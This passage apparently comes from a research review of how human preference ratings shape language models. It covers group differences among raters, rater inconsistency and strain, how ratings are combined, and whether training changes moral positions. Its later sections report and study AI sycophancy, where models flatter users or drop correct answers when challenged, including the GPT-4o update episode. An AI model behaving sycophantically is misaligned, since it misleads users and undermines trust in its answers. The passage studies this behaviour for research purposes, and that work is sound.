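Comparing average ratings between groups can mislead if the groups ask about different things. In PRISM, participants' backgrounds somewhat influenced the topics they raised, although people of many backgrounds discussed every topic. If older participants asked more about politics, for example, and models answered political questions badly, older people would seem harsher raters.

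Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, avoided this problem by drawing the prompts and answers for all raters from the same set. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, stereotyping, sensitivity, emotional awareness and helpfulness. All the prompts concerned gender. The answers came from a model without safety filters, so raters were likely to see some objectionable answers.

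The regression separated the effects of country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity. Regressions of this type usually express an effect as a change in the odds of giving a higher rating. If the paper's percentages are changes in odds, the corresponding changes in probability are smaller. The last column of the table shows what share of each group would reach a rating level that half of its comparison group reached.

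| Group and comparison | Quality rated | Reported difference | Share reaching the level, if 50% of the comparison group did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | −18% | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotyping | −20.9% | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitivity | +27.9% | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 56% |
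| Black raters, compared with white raters | Sensitivity | +58% | 61% |
| Black raters, compared with white raters | Emotional awareness | +44% | 59% |
| Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | −40.6% | 37% |

The other combinations of these four traits and five qualities showed no significant difference. Ratings of helpfulness, the quality closest to what most preference data record, varied only with age. The differences by sex may be larger than they would be on other topics, because every prompt was about gender.

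These figures don't show which group was right. If men rated a remark about women as less toxic than women did, the men may have missed something, or the women may have read hostility into it. Whether a rater's identity is morally irrelevant is a question for the philosophical part of the argument.

### Training models on one group's ratings

Ali's team then tested whether such differences affect a trained model. They used DPO to train separate versions on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black raters. The two groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

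Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on white and Black raters' ratings differed by about the same amount. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. The differences in one quality did not carry over to the other. For instance, training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

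Conservatives and Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the answers, but models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. This may be because raters who already find most answers emotionally aware give a model less pressure to improve. It may also be because GPT-4o-mini's scores reflect a standard closer to that of liberal and white raters. The researchers report that these scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but the experts may have used the same standard. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of raters changes a model, but weaker evidence that one group's ratings make it better.

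### Studies that find little difference

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary advice and found almost no difference between groups. It turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 realistic dilemmas. Ten people chose between two actions in each dilemma, one of which expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. In one, a manager who feared layoffs wondered whether to admit this to an equally frightened team, and 90% of raters recommended hiding the fear.

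Across the empathy dilemmas, raters from England, the United States and elsewhere each favoured the empathetic action 42% of the time. Men and women differed by no more than 2 points on any of the four traits. The largest national difference was on emotion regulation, at 50% for England and 46% for the United States. Raters under 35 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% in the older groups.

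The 550 raters were mostly American or British, so the study can't show much about wider cultural differences. Averaging over many dilemmas can also hide disagreement. If one group would support a friend but not a stranger, and another would do the opposite, each group chooses the supportive action in half of the cases. Their averages match even though the groups disagree about both people.

A smaller study, *That is Unacceptable* (Lo, Araque and colleagues, 2025), looked for a link between demographic traits and moral outlook. Its 57 participants were students, activists and researchers. They judged YouTube comments about six celebrities involved in controversies and completed a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory, which describes a person's morality by the weight they give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The study found no significant correlation between these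 weights and gender, age or participant type.

The result is weak evidence that demographic traits don't matter. With only 57 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.26 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. The participants were also mostly young, and the researchers left out nationality and ethnicity because the sample was too unbalanced.

However, the same study gives a real example of averages hiding disagreement. Lo and colleagues used questionnaire answers to divide participants into two groups, one of which put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity. On a scale from 1 (acceptable) to 4 (unacceptable), both groups gave the comments an average of 2.03. But they differed slightly on comments about particular people. The group that valued loyalty more judged comments about Ellen DeGeneres more harshly (2.27, compared with 2.05) and comments about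 the singer Lizzo less harshly (2.59, compared with 2.72).

### Why similar groups can contain very different people

Ali's results and Taubenfeld's conflict less than they seem to, because both are compatible with groups whose ratings overlap heavily. If two groups' average ratings differed by a fifth of a standard deviation, a randomly chosen member of the higher-rating group would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen member of the other group only about 56% of the time. Group membership would explain about 1% of the variation in ratings, and the rest would come from differences within the groups, including raters' inconsistency.

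Raters in Ali's study disagreed considerably with others in their own group, so a developer who hired only women, or only conservatives, would still collect conflicting ratings. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among white raters and 0.44 among Black raters.

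Zhang's team found the same pattern within countries. They surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Some answers differed in whether they favoured tradition and religion or reason and social change, and others in whether they put personal autonomy or economic and physical security first. In each country, preferences centred near the middle of both scales. But a substantial share of people favoured each of the four combinations of values, so nationality was a poor guide to which answers someone would choose.

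People also agree more about some qualities than others. PRISM participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. They rated the importance of an AI reflecting their values at only 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. Averages therefore represent what people want from a factual answer fairly well, but they obscure wide disagreement over how closely a model should share their values.

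Although individuals differ so much, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, found that training a model on each person's own ratings helped only slightly. They invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years and compared a small Llama model trained on everyone's PRISM ratings with one that also learned each participant's own preferences. Participants saw first answers from these two models and two others, without knowing which was which. They chose the personalised model 31.8% of the time and the one trained on pooled ratings 28.5%, where chance would give 25%. After longer conversations, they rated the personalised model only 1.5 points higher out of 100.

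One of the other models received a short description of the user's age, gender, employment and similar facts. Its average rating was 52, compared with 65 for the personalised model. Its answers were shorter than the personalised model's, which explains part of the gap, but the demographic facts clearly gave it little information about what people wanted.

The small gain from personalisation doesn't prove that people want the same things, because a typical PRISM participant had supplied only 19 comparisons to learn from. Participants also shared some preferences, such as liking longer and more specific answers, and a model can learn these from anyone's ratings.

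Small group differences can still matter in training. A difference that raises the probability of a choice from 50% to 55% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. In the idealised case used earlier, strong optimisation (β = 4) turns this into a 69% preference. The same difference would barely help predict one person's vote, which depends mostly on other things.

### Pay, instructions and disturbing material

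Research projects often publish what they pay raters. Meta paid Community Alignment's raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. PRISM participants received £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, and those who returned for the follow-up received £12 an hour.

Conditions in commercial data work are harder to establish. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews press reports and research on people who label data for AI companies. These sources describe low pay, insecure contracts, high daily volumes, and little support for workers who repeatedly see violent or abusive material. Large companies often hire through outside vendors, some of which charge far more than they pay the workers. Most of this evidence comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers decide whether material breaks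 the rules. There is less evidence about people who compare two answers, and public sources rarely show whether the same people do both jobs.

Disturbing material could affect preference data in two ways. A worker who spends the morning labelling violent posts might still feel the strain when comparing answers in the afternoon. Or the comparisons themselves might involve suicide, abuse or violence. Some comparisons certainly do, since Anthropic had workers on one part of HH-RLHF try to provoke harmful answers.

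Instructions differ widely between projects, and they can affect ratings even when the raters are the same. PRISM deliberately gave raters no guidelines on what makes an answer good, while Community Alignment's raters went through a training phase and attention tests. Lodoen and Orchard warn that unclear instructions can bias ratings in one direction as well as lower their quality. Such a bias would come from the people who wrote the instructions rather than from the raters' own values.

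Time limits might also lead raters to prefer plausible answers over correct ones. In the experiment on misleading answers described earlier, readers had three minutes to judge each answer and accepted many wrong ones. But the researchers gave everyone the same limit, so the experiment can't show how much the lack of time contributed to these mistakes.

### How strain would show in the data

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the term *rater state shift* for a sustained change in how raters feel, pay attention or cope during their work. It becomes a *rater state confound* if the recorded choice reflects this change rather than a stable judgment of the answers. Their paper offers a framework for detecting the problem but doesn't measure it, and the numbers in its calculations are illustrative.

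In the simplest version of the model, a fraction f of the votes come from raters under strain, and strain changes the chance that they choose a certain kind of answer by δ:

share of votes = share without strain + f × δ

Suppose that raters are normally split 50–50 between a comforting answer and a more critical one. If 20% of votes come from strained raters, who choose the comforting answer 15 percentage points more often, the comforting answer's share of votes rises to 53%. A reward model trained on these votes would score the comforting answer 0.12 higher. A language model strongly optimised against that reward (β = 4) would then give the comforting answer 62% of the time instead of 50%.

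Collecting more votes under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift. It might not even add much information, because raters who share a vendor, a schedule and the same upsetting material may change together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard formula from survey research:

effective number of raters = actual number / (1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups)

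If 1,000 raters were split into groups of 200, and votes within each group had a correlation of 0.1, the data would be about as informative as votes from 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who rate AI answers.

If strain affects ratings, a worker's choices should drift during a session or over weeks, especially after many distressing prompts. Choices should also shift at about the same time among workers at the same vendor, for example when sensitive material suddenly increases. The hypothesis becomes less likely if choices stay stable after researchers control for changes in topic, model version and instructions.

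Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also predict that strained raters will favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional validation and put off any advice, mainly in conversations about distress or loneliness. The most direct test would check whether this preference grows as a worker sees more disturbing material, but it requires companies' private records of who rated what and when. Some of the other predictions concern the finished models, which outsiders can examine. But a very comforting model is poor evidence of strained raters, since its developer may have wanted it to be comforting.

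Tired or hurried raters may rely more on features they can see at a glance, such as length, headings or a firm tone. If so, the win-rate changes for these features should grow towards the end of a session. To show that time spent rating caused this growth, researchers would need to randomly assign the same pairs of answers to the beginning or end of sessions. Otherwise, the later pairs might just be harder to judge.

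### Ratings without a settled preference

A rating can be unreliable even when the rater is rested and well paid. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a range from *non-attitudes*, where a person has no preference but answers anyway, to genuine preferences, which stay much the same over time and when the wording changes. To illustrate the range, they examined 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave the same answer to the same prompt scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

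| Type of response | Example | Share of the 44 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real preference | A simple greeting received 10, 50 and 100 | 57% |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 | 32% |
| Measurement artifact: something goes wrong in the rating itself | An answer that only repeated the prompt received 47 and 1 | 9% |
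| Genuine preference, not yet settled | An answer agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person received 63 and 85 | 2% |

The shares describe only ratings that had already proved inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings reflect no real preference. The categories also depend on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly have a preference about. Some cases may have a simpler explanation. PRISM participants usually scored an answer next to others, so the same greeting might have deserved a higher score beside three bad answers than beside three good ones.

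Ghafouri's team also looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, much more than the overall rate. This is probably because a few consistent raters contributed many of the pairs while a typical rater had only a few, which makes individual rates imprecise.

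PluriHarms examined three pairs of prompts, each pair expressing the same meaning in different words. Raters' scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another wording of it. A model trained on such ratings could learn to treat a dangerous request as acceptable because of how it is worded.

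People may still have lasting views about AI despite these results. When PRISM participants returned after two years and saw their own earlier descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, though agreeing with one's own statement is an easy test. In the same experiment, participants both scored and ranked four models, and the model they scored highest was also their first-ranked model in 68.8% of trials. People's general wishes seem more stable than their judgments of particular answers, and reward models learn from those judgments.

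### Does inconsistency lean in one direction?

In PluriHarms, less consistent raters tended to give lower harm scores, so their unstable ratings would not largely cancel out, as errors equally likely to be too high or too low would. The more consistent half of the raters scored harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Across individuals, inconsistency and average harm score had a correlation of −0.65. When Ghafouri's team removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

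The finding matters for safety training because it suggests that unreliable raters could make a dataset more permissive as well as noisier. The stricter verdicts weren't necessarily correct, though. A person who scores nearly every prompt 100 is consistent but may not be judging carefully. Someone who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary, and so is more likely to be counted as inconsistent. In a dataset where many prompts seem harmful, this could produce part of the correlation. Removing raters at random would also change some close verdicts, so the unreliable raters' leniency may not explain all of the 18.6%.

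Judging by these data, developers can't avoid the problem by hiring different kinds of people, because demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the variation in raters' inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. They leave open whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

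### Random error and shared error

How a rater's mistake affects a trained model depends on whether other raters tend to make the same one. In the padded expense claims example, suppose that 60% of attentive raters prefer the answer that advises talking to the friend first, and that 30% of all votes come from people who aren't paying attention.

If the inattentive raters choose at random, the advice to talk first still wins 57% of the votes (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%). The reward model learns a weaker preference, but with enough votes it will learn the right order. If they instead choose the firmer answer, which advises reporting, 90% of the time, the advice to talk first wins only 45% (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%). This reverses the order, and more votes of the same kind will make the wrong result look more certain.

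Misclicks and widely varying scores for a greeting are probably close to random. The tendency to miss errors in assertive answers is shared, since it appeared in the average over many raters. The lean towards lower harm scores is also shared, if it reflects a mistake and not just a different use of the scale. Differences between groups may not be mistakes. When women and men disagree about whether a remark is toxic, for example, each group may be applying its own standard correctly.

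Common quality checks detect random error much better than shared error. Raters who all trust a confident tone will agree with one another, so a company that selects for agreement may keep these people. Checking whether each rater is consistent doesn't solve this, because the same tone can sway a person every time. It also can't detect raters who understand the task differently. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent.

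Researchers can't find an error that raters share just by collecting more ratings. They can check factual claims independently, and they can test the effect of tone or length by changing only that feature and seeing whether raters' choices change. On a moral question, these experiments can show that tone affected the vote, but not which answer was right. What random and shared errors imply for a model's moral views depends on the philosophical standard for debunking those views.

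### Pooling divided ratings into one score

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so very different kinds of disagreement among raters can produce the same scores. Suppose 55 of 100 raters choose the advice to report the friend. Nearly all the raters might have only a slight preference, they might be split into two camps with strong and opposite convictions, or most might have no view and be guessing. In each case, the Bradley-Terry formula scores that advice 0.2 higher than the other answer.

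Telling these cases apart requires several people's ratings of the same answers, and ideally repeated ratings by the same person. HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one rater for each prompt. Community Alignment has at least ten for 2,582 of its prompts, so researchers can see whether raters disagreed, though not always why.

Forcing people to pick a winner can also hide what they agree on. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three people assigned to the prompt accepted more than one answer. A method that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the others. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence. A person could reasonably accept either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia in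 its wider form was established.

The 79% figure mainly shows that participants were easy to satisfy. They accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one answer with majority support. The reasons they wrote down are better evidence that some of the discarded answers reflected coherent local or cultural viewpoints. Still, preferring B to A doesn't imply that A is unacceptable, and a vote between the two can't record whether the rater would accept both. If most people would accept either piece of advice about the friend, there is little reason for a model to press one of them.

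How ratings are combined can affect a model more than the choice of raters does. Ali and colleagues combined the same toxicity ratings in five ways, trained models on the results, and measured how far toxicity fell compared with an untrained model.

| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each answer | −0.229 |
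| Use the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.084 more than majority voting did, while the difference between models trained on women's and men's ratings was only 0.035. Keeping every rating gives a model more examples, which could explain some of its advantage but is probably not the main reason for it, because averaging did almost as well with just one rating for each answer. An average can still reflect a minority's strong objection, which a majority vote drops.

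This result favours averaging over voting when the aim is to reduce toxicity, because a minority of raters may have noticed a real harm. It is less clear that averaging suits moral disagreement. If half of the raters think reporting the friend is a duty and half think it is a betrayal, averaging would put both the advice to report and the advice not to report in the middle of the scale. That score would misrepresent nearly every rater's view, and a model trained on it could not learn that people were divided.

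## Do these influences reach a model's moral dispositions?

Preference-based training can make a model more flattering, as researchers have measured in models trained on human ratings. It usually affects the moral positions a model states less, unless the training data clearly favour one side. There is very little direct evidence that raters' liking for long or firm answers has changed what any model recommends on a moral question.

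### Two routes from votes to dispositions

Sometimes the rewarded feature is itself a moral disposition. Flattery is a way of treating people, so if raters' preference for flattering answers makes the trained model flatter more, it has directly affected a moral disposition. The same is true of sounding more certain than the evidence justifies.

Length is not a moral disposition, but it may accompany a moral stance. In the expenses case, answers that advise reporting the friend might run longer because they explain how to make a report. Raters who like long answers would then choose that advice more often, whatever they think of it. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Let m be 1 if an answer advises reporting and 0 if it doesn't, let l be its length, and let b_m and b_l be the true rewards for each. An analysis that leaves out length will find:

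apparent reward for the stance = b_m + b_l × Cov(l, m) / Var(m)

The fraction is the slope from a regression of length on stance. Since m is either 0 or 1, the slope is the difference in average length between answers that advise reporting and answers that don't.

Suppose raters don't care about the advice, so b_m = 0, but 100 extra words raise an answer's score by 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% win rate. If answers that advise reporting are 25 words longer on average, the slope is 0.25 when length is in hundreds of words. The apparent reward for the advice is then 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, or a win rate of 52.5%. If both kinds of answer are equally long on average, the slope and the apparent reward are both zero, however much raters like length. The formula is exact for linear regression and a good approximation for the Bradley-Terry model when effects are this small.

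A reward model can usually detect length, so it may correctly learn to reward length and not the advice. But optimisation can still shift the advice, because it makes whole high-scoring answers more likely, including the advice in them. If the model's answers that advise reporting are 25 words longer than its other answers, they score 0.1 higher on average. In the earlier ideal case, a model that began by giving each kind of advice half the time would advise reporting 52.5% of the time at β = 1 and 60% at β = 4, provided that lengths vary equally within the two groups. A real model might instead learn to write longer answers with either kind of advice, which would weaken the effect.

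Length and endorsement can also be negatively related, as in the Reddit data that Lamparth and colleagues analysed, where answers endorsing the poster's behaviour were shorter than the others. To know which way a preference for length pushes a model's moral advice, one therefore has to measure which advice tends to be longer.

### When optimisation increases agreement

The mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues applies to both routes, because it asks only whether a behaviour and a high reward tend to occur together. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's mistaken view and 0 if it corrects the user. In the ideal case, optimisation changes the share of agreeing answers by:

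change = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

Here r is an answer's score, and both terms are calculated over the answers that the model would have given before optimisation. Agreement increases exactly when the covariance is positive. Under weak optimisation, this means that agreeing answers have a higher average score than corrections. A similar condition applies to best-of-N selection, in which a model generates N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one.

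The paper also works out when raters' votes produce such a gap in scores. The gap depends only on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction, and on the average log-odds of the agreeing answer winning rather than how often it wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average score is about 0.09 lower than that of corrections, so weak optimisation would make agreement slightly rarer. The agreeability margins found in preference data therefore aren't enough to predict which way training will push a model.

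Shapira's team tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's earlier answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Public reward models trained on human comparisons gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to a different model. As N increased, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward models had favored it and less common on the rest. This second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

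The best-of-N result is roughly what one would expect, since the same reward model measures the gap and selects the answers. It mainly shows that gaps measured on answers written to instructions carry over to answers a model writes without them. The two sets of instructions also produced different styles, and the researchers did not control for length or positive tone. Some of the apparent reward for agreement may therefore be a reward for an encouraging tone, which would be an example of the second route. Because the questions were factual, the 30% to 40% figure may not hold for moral questions.

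To prevent amplification, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false view:

λ = (1/β) × log(average e^(βr) of agreeing answers / average e^(βr) of corrections)

If this value is negative, the penalty is zero. If agreeing answers always score 0.5 higher, the penalty is 0.5 and cancels the advantage. The paper proves that this correction keeps agreement from rising above its starting level while changing the result of training as little as possible, but the correction doesn't remove agreement that was already there. The paper doesn't test the correction, although it cites earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

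The penalty would be hard to apply to moral advice because developers would need to know in which prompts the user is wrong. For example, if a user says that reporting a friend would be a betrayal, someone has to decide whether that is false.

### Training on people's ratings

PRISM-X provides the most direct experimental evidence linking human ratings to flattery. Kirk and colleagues compared the pooled and personalised models described earlier with two models not trained on PRISM ratings. An AI grader scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 on four traits, and the researchers estimated how each trait affected participants' ratings out of 100, holding length and the other traits fixed.

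| Trait | Difference in the models trained on PRISM ratings | Effect of one more point of the trait on a participant's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: excessive agreement, flattery and avoidance of disagreement | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking: acting as a friend instead of a tool | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Specificity: concrete, tailored content | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Opinionatedness: taking clear positions | −0.11 | No clear effect |

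The trained models' first answers were also 71 characters longer. The odds that a participant would choose an answer rose by a factor of 1.57 for each additional 100 characters, so an answer 100 characters longer than an otherwise equal one had a 61% chance of being chosen.

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of how much each change pleased participants. The increase in sycophancy was worth about 1.1 rating points, and the increase in specificity was worth about 2.2.

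The figures in the table combine the two trained models, so they don't show that learning individual preferences increases flattery more than learning pooled ones. The starting model had already gone through Meta's preference training, so the changes add to whatever effects that training had. The participants rewarded sycophancy in new conversations, two years after giving the ratings used for training. This makes it plausible that the original ratings favoured sycophancy too, but doesn't prove that votes for flattery caused the increase.

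The slight fall in opinionatedness is consistent with the original PRISM ratings, which were lower for answers that asserted definitive opinions. Participants in the new experiment, however, neither rewarded nor penalised clear positions.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o describes a similar problem in a commercial product, with less experimental control. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT users, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also says that user votes can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on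 short-term feedback.

User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' reactions. It completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

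OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It doesn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so we can't tell how much they contributed. OpenAI also says that user memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. The episode is good evidence that the balance of reward signals can change how a model treats people, but weaker evidence that user votes were the main cause.

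Unlike a rater comparing answers, a user who gives a thumbs vote judges a single answer to their own question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since someone who holds a mistaken view may reward answers that share it. The GPT-4o case fits this conjecture but doesn't test it.

### Sycophancy without votes for flattery

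A model can also become more sycophantic without anyone choosing flattering answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open model with published training data. They challenged the models' correct answers to 1,000 factual questions, for example by asking "Are you sure?" The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after.

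No human raters labelled the answers used for DPO. In about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen answer and a very small one wrote the rejected one, on the assumption that the large model's answers would be better. In most of the others, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models.

The large Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, but the training answers showed no sign of this. Across the dataset, 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view in the user's prompt. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Anyone who read the data would probably have concluded that it discouraged sycophancy.

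Blank and colleagues then trained the model on only the pairs written by the two Qwen models, and its sycophancy rate rose to 35%. When they reversed the labels, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. Both runs used the same texts, so the difference must have come from which writer was preferred. Across 15 pairs of writers, the log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Removing up to 60,000 of the answer pairs that seemed most responsible had little effect, which suggests the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

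This is an extreme version of the second route. The chosen answers win because they are better overall, and the model that wrote them is also sycophantic, although the answers themselves show no sycophancy. Controlling for features of the text, as researchers do with length, would therefore not reveal it. Shapira's condition can still hold, since it applies to any reward, but the reward for agreement need not come from raters who favour agreement.

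An increase in sycophancy after preference-based training therefore doesn't prove that raters prefer sycophancy. They might cause the same increase by choosing better answers, if the models that write better answers also tend to be more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues found that larger models are often more sycophantic, but they didn't train on human votes, so this explanation remains an inference. It could explain part of the PRISM-X result, because PRISM participants rated answers from 21 models.

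The finding doesn't rule out human raters as a source of sycophancy either. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters favoured visible agreement in the answers, and PRISM-X participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic models. The way developers produce the answers also matters. The developers of Tülu 3, another open model, used GPT-judged answers from many models, and sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank's team replaced these with answers from the large and small Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. All of these tests used factual questions and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether a model would also become more likely to approve of a user's conduct.

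### Do moral positions change?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested small Llama and Qwen models repeatedly during training to find out when models acquire their positions. They adapted 550 questions on 11 topics from PRISM, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. In a check of 100 cases, its classifications matched the researchers' judgments 92% of the time.

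The largest changes came before preference-based training, when the models learned to imitate example answers. After imitating WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, one Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. Most of the change happened in the first tenth of that stage. When the same model imitated Alpaca, a set of artificial examples, its share of neutral answers barely rose, but its share of supportive answers rose by 15 points. Neither dataset was meant to teach a view on immigration.

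The researchers then trained these models on preference data with three methods: DPO, PPO (reinforcement learning with a reward model) and SimPO (a simpler relative of DPO). The table shows the percentage-point changes after training on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset.

| Topic | Supportive answers: PPO | DPO | SimPO | Neutral answers: PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 | −5 | −13 | −10 |
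| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 | −18 | −10 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal and report that positions on abortion also stayed stable after training on HH-RLHF. This is the most important null result on moral positions, but "minimal" seems to understate some of the changes. Supportive answers on climate change rose by 27 points, and neutral answers became less common in all nine cases. The results are better evidence that ordinary preference data don't reverse a model's positions than that they leave those positions unchanged.

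UltraFeedback's scores come from an AI model, so human raters can't have directly caused the fall in neutral answers, although the fall is consistent with their dislike of evasion.

Bhatia's team suspected that positions moved little because the two answers in a pair usually took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or style. To test this, they had a large Qwen model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts. They then labelled either all the supporting answers or all the opposing answers as preferred. With the supporting answers preferred, support on immigration rose by 53 points with DPO and 15 with SimPO. It didn't change with PPO, probably because PPO penalizes drifting from the starting model. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes.

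Preference-based training can therefore change moral positions considerably if the data contrast them clearly. The second route also depends on this contrast, because a preference for length can favour advice to report a friend only if the compared answers differ in their advice. If both answers recommend reporting, the model learns nothing about which advice is better, even if raters always choose the longer one.

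When data favour one side, training can exaggerate the imbalance. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They then trained some models by imitation alone and others by imitation followed by DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt), or both.

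All of these methods made the models more one-sided than their data on reworded training questions. The models' answers to new questions also shifted towards the favoured group, but by less. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers matched the proportions in the data more closely.

Existing political leanings could also be hard to remove with preference-based training. After DPO on evenly balanced data, models stayed close to their initial leaning, and a model with an extreme leaning needed data that clearly favoured the other side. But a second round of imitation on roughly balanced data removed the leaning. Political leanings also passed to smaller models trained only on a leaning model's answers to tasks such as maths problems, much as sycophancy did through neutral data.

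Liu and colleagues trained on explicit answers to opinion questions, so their experiment shows what happens when data favour a stance, but not how an irrelevant feature could make data favour one. The smallest imbalance they tested was 60 to 40, whereas the imbalance in the example about length was only 52.5 to 47.5. It is unclear whether training would exaggerate such a slight difference.

### Measured and inferred links

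Studies of flattery have found that some raters favour agreement, some reward models score it higher, and some models trained on human ratings became more sycophantic. These findings come from different data, however, so it is still an inference that the raters' preference caused the models' sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that optimising answers against a model of human preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for sycophancy, which connects the last two findings. But sycophancy did not increase on average in the three open models that Yang and colleagues tested, and Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic during DPO.

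The evidence on moral positions has a larger gap. Researchers have shown that raters reward length and that preference data with clearly opposed stances can change a model's positions. None of these studies measured whether longer or firmer answers in preference data tend to favour particular moral stances, or whether such a link changed a trained model's advice. Lamparth's figure for Reddit posts comes from trained models' answers, not from the answers raters compared.

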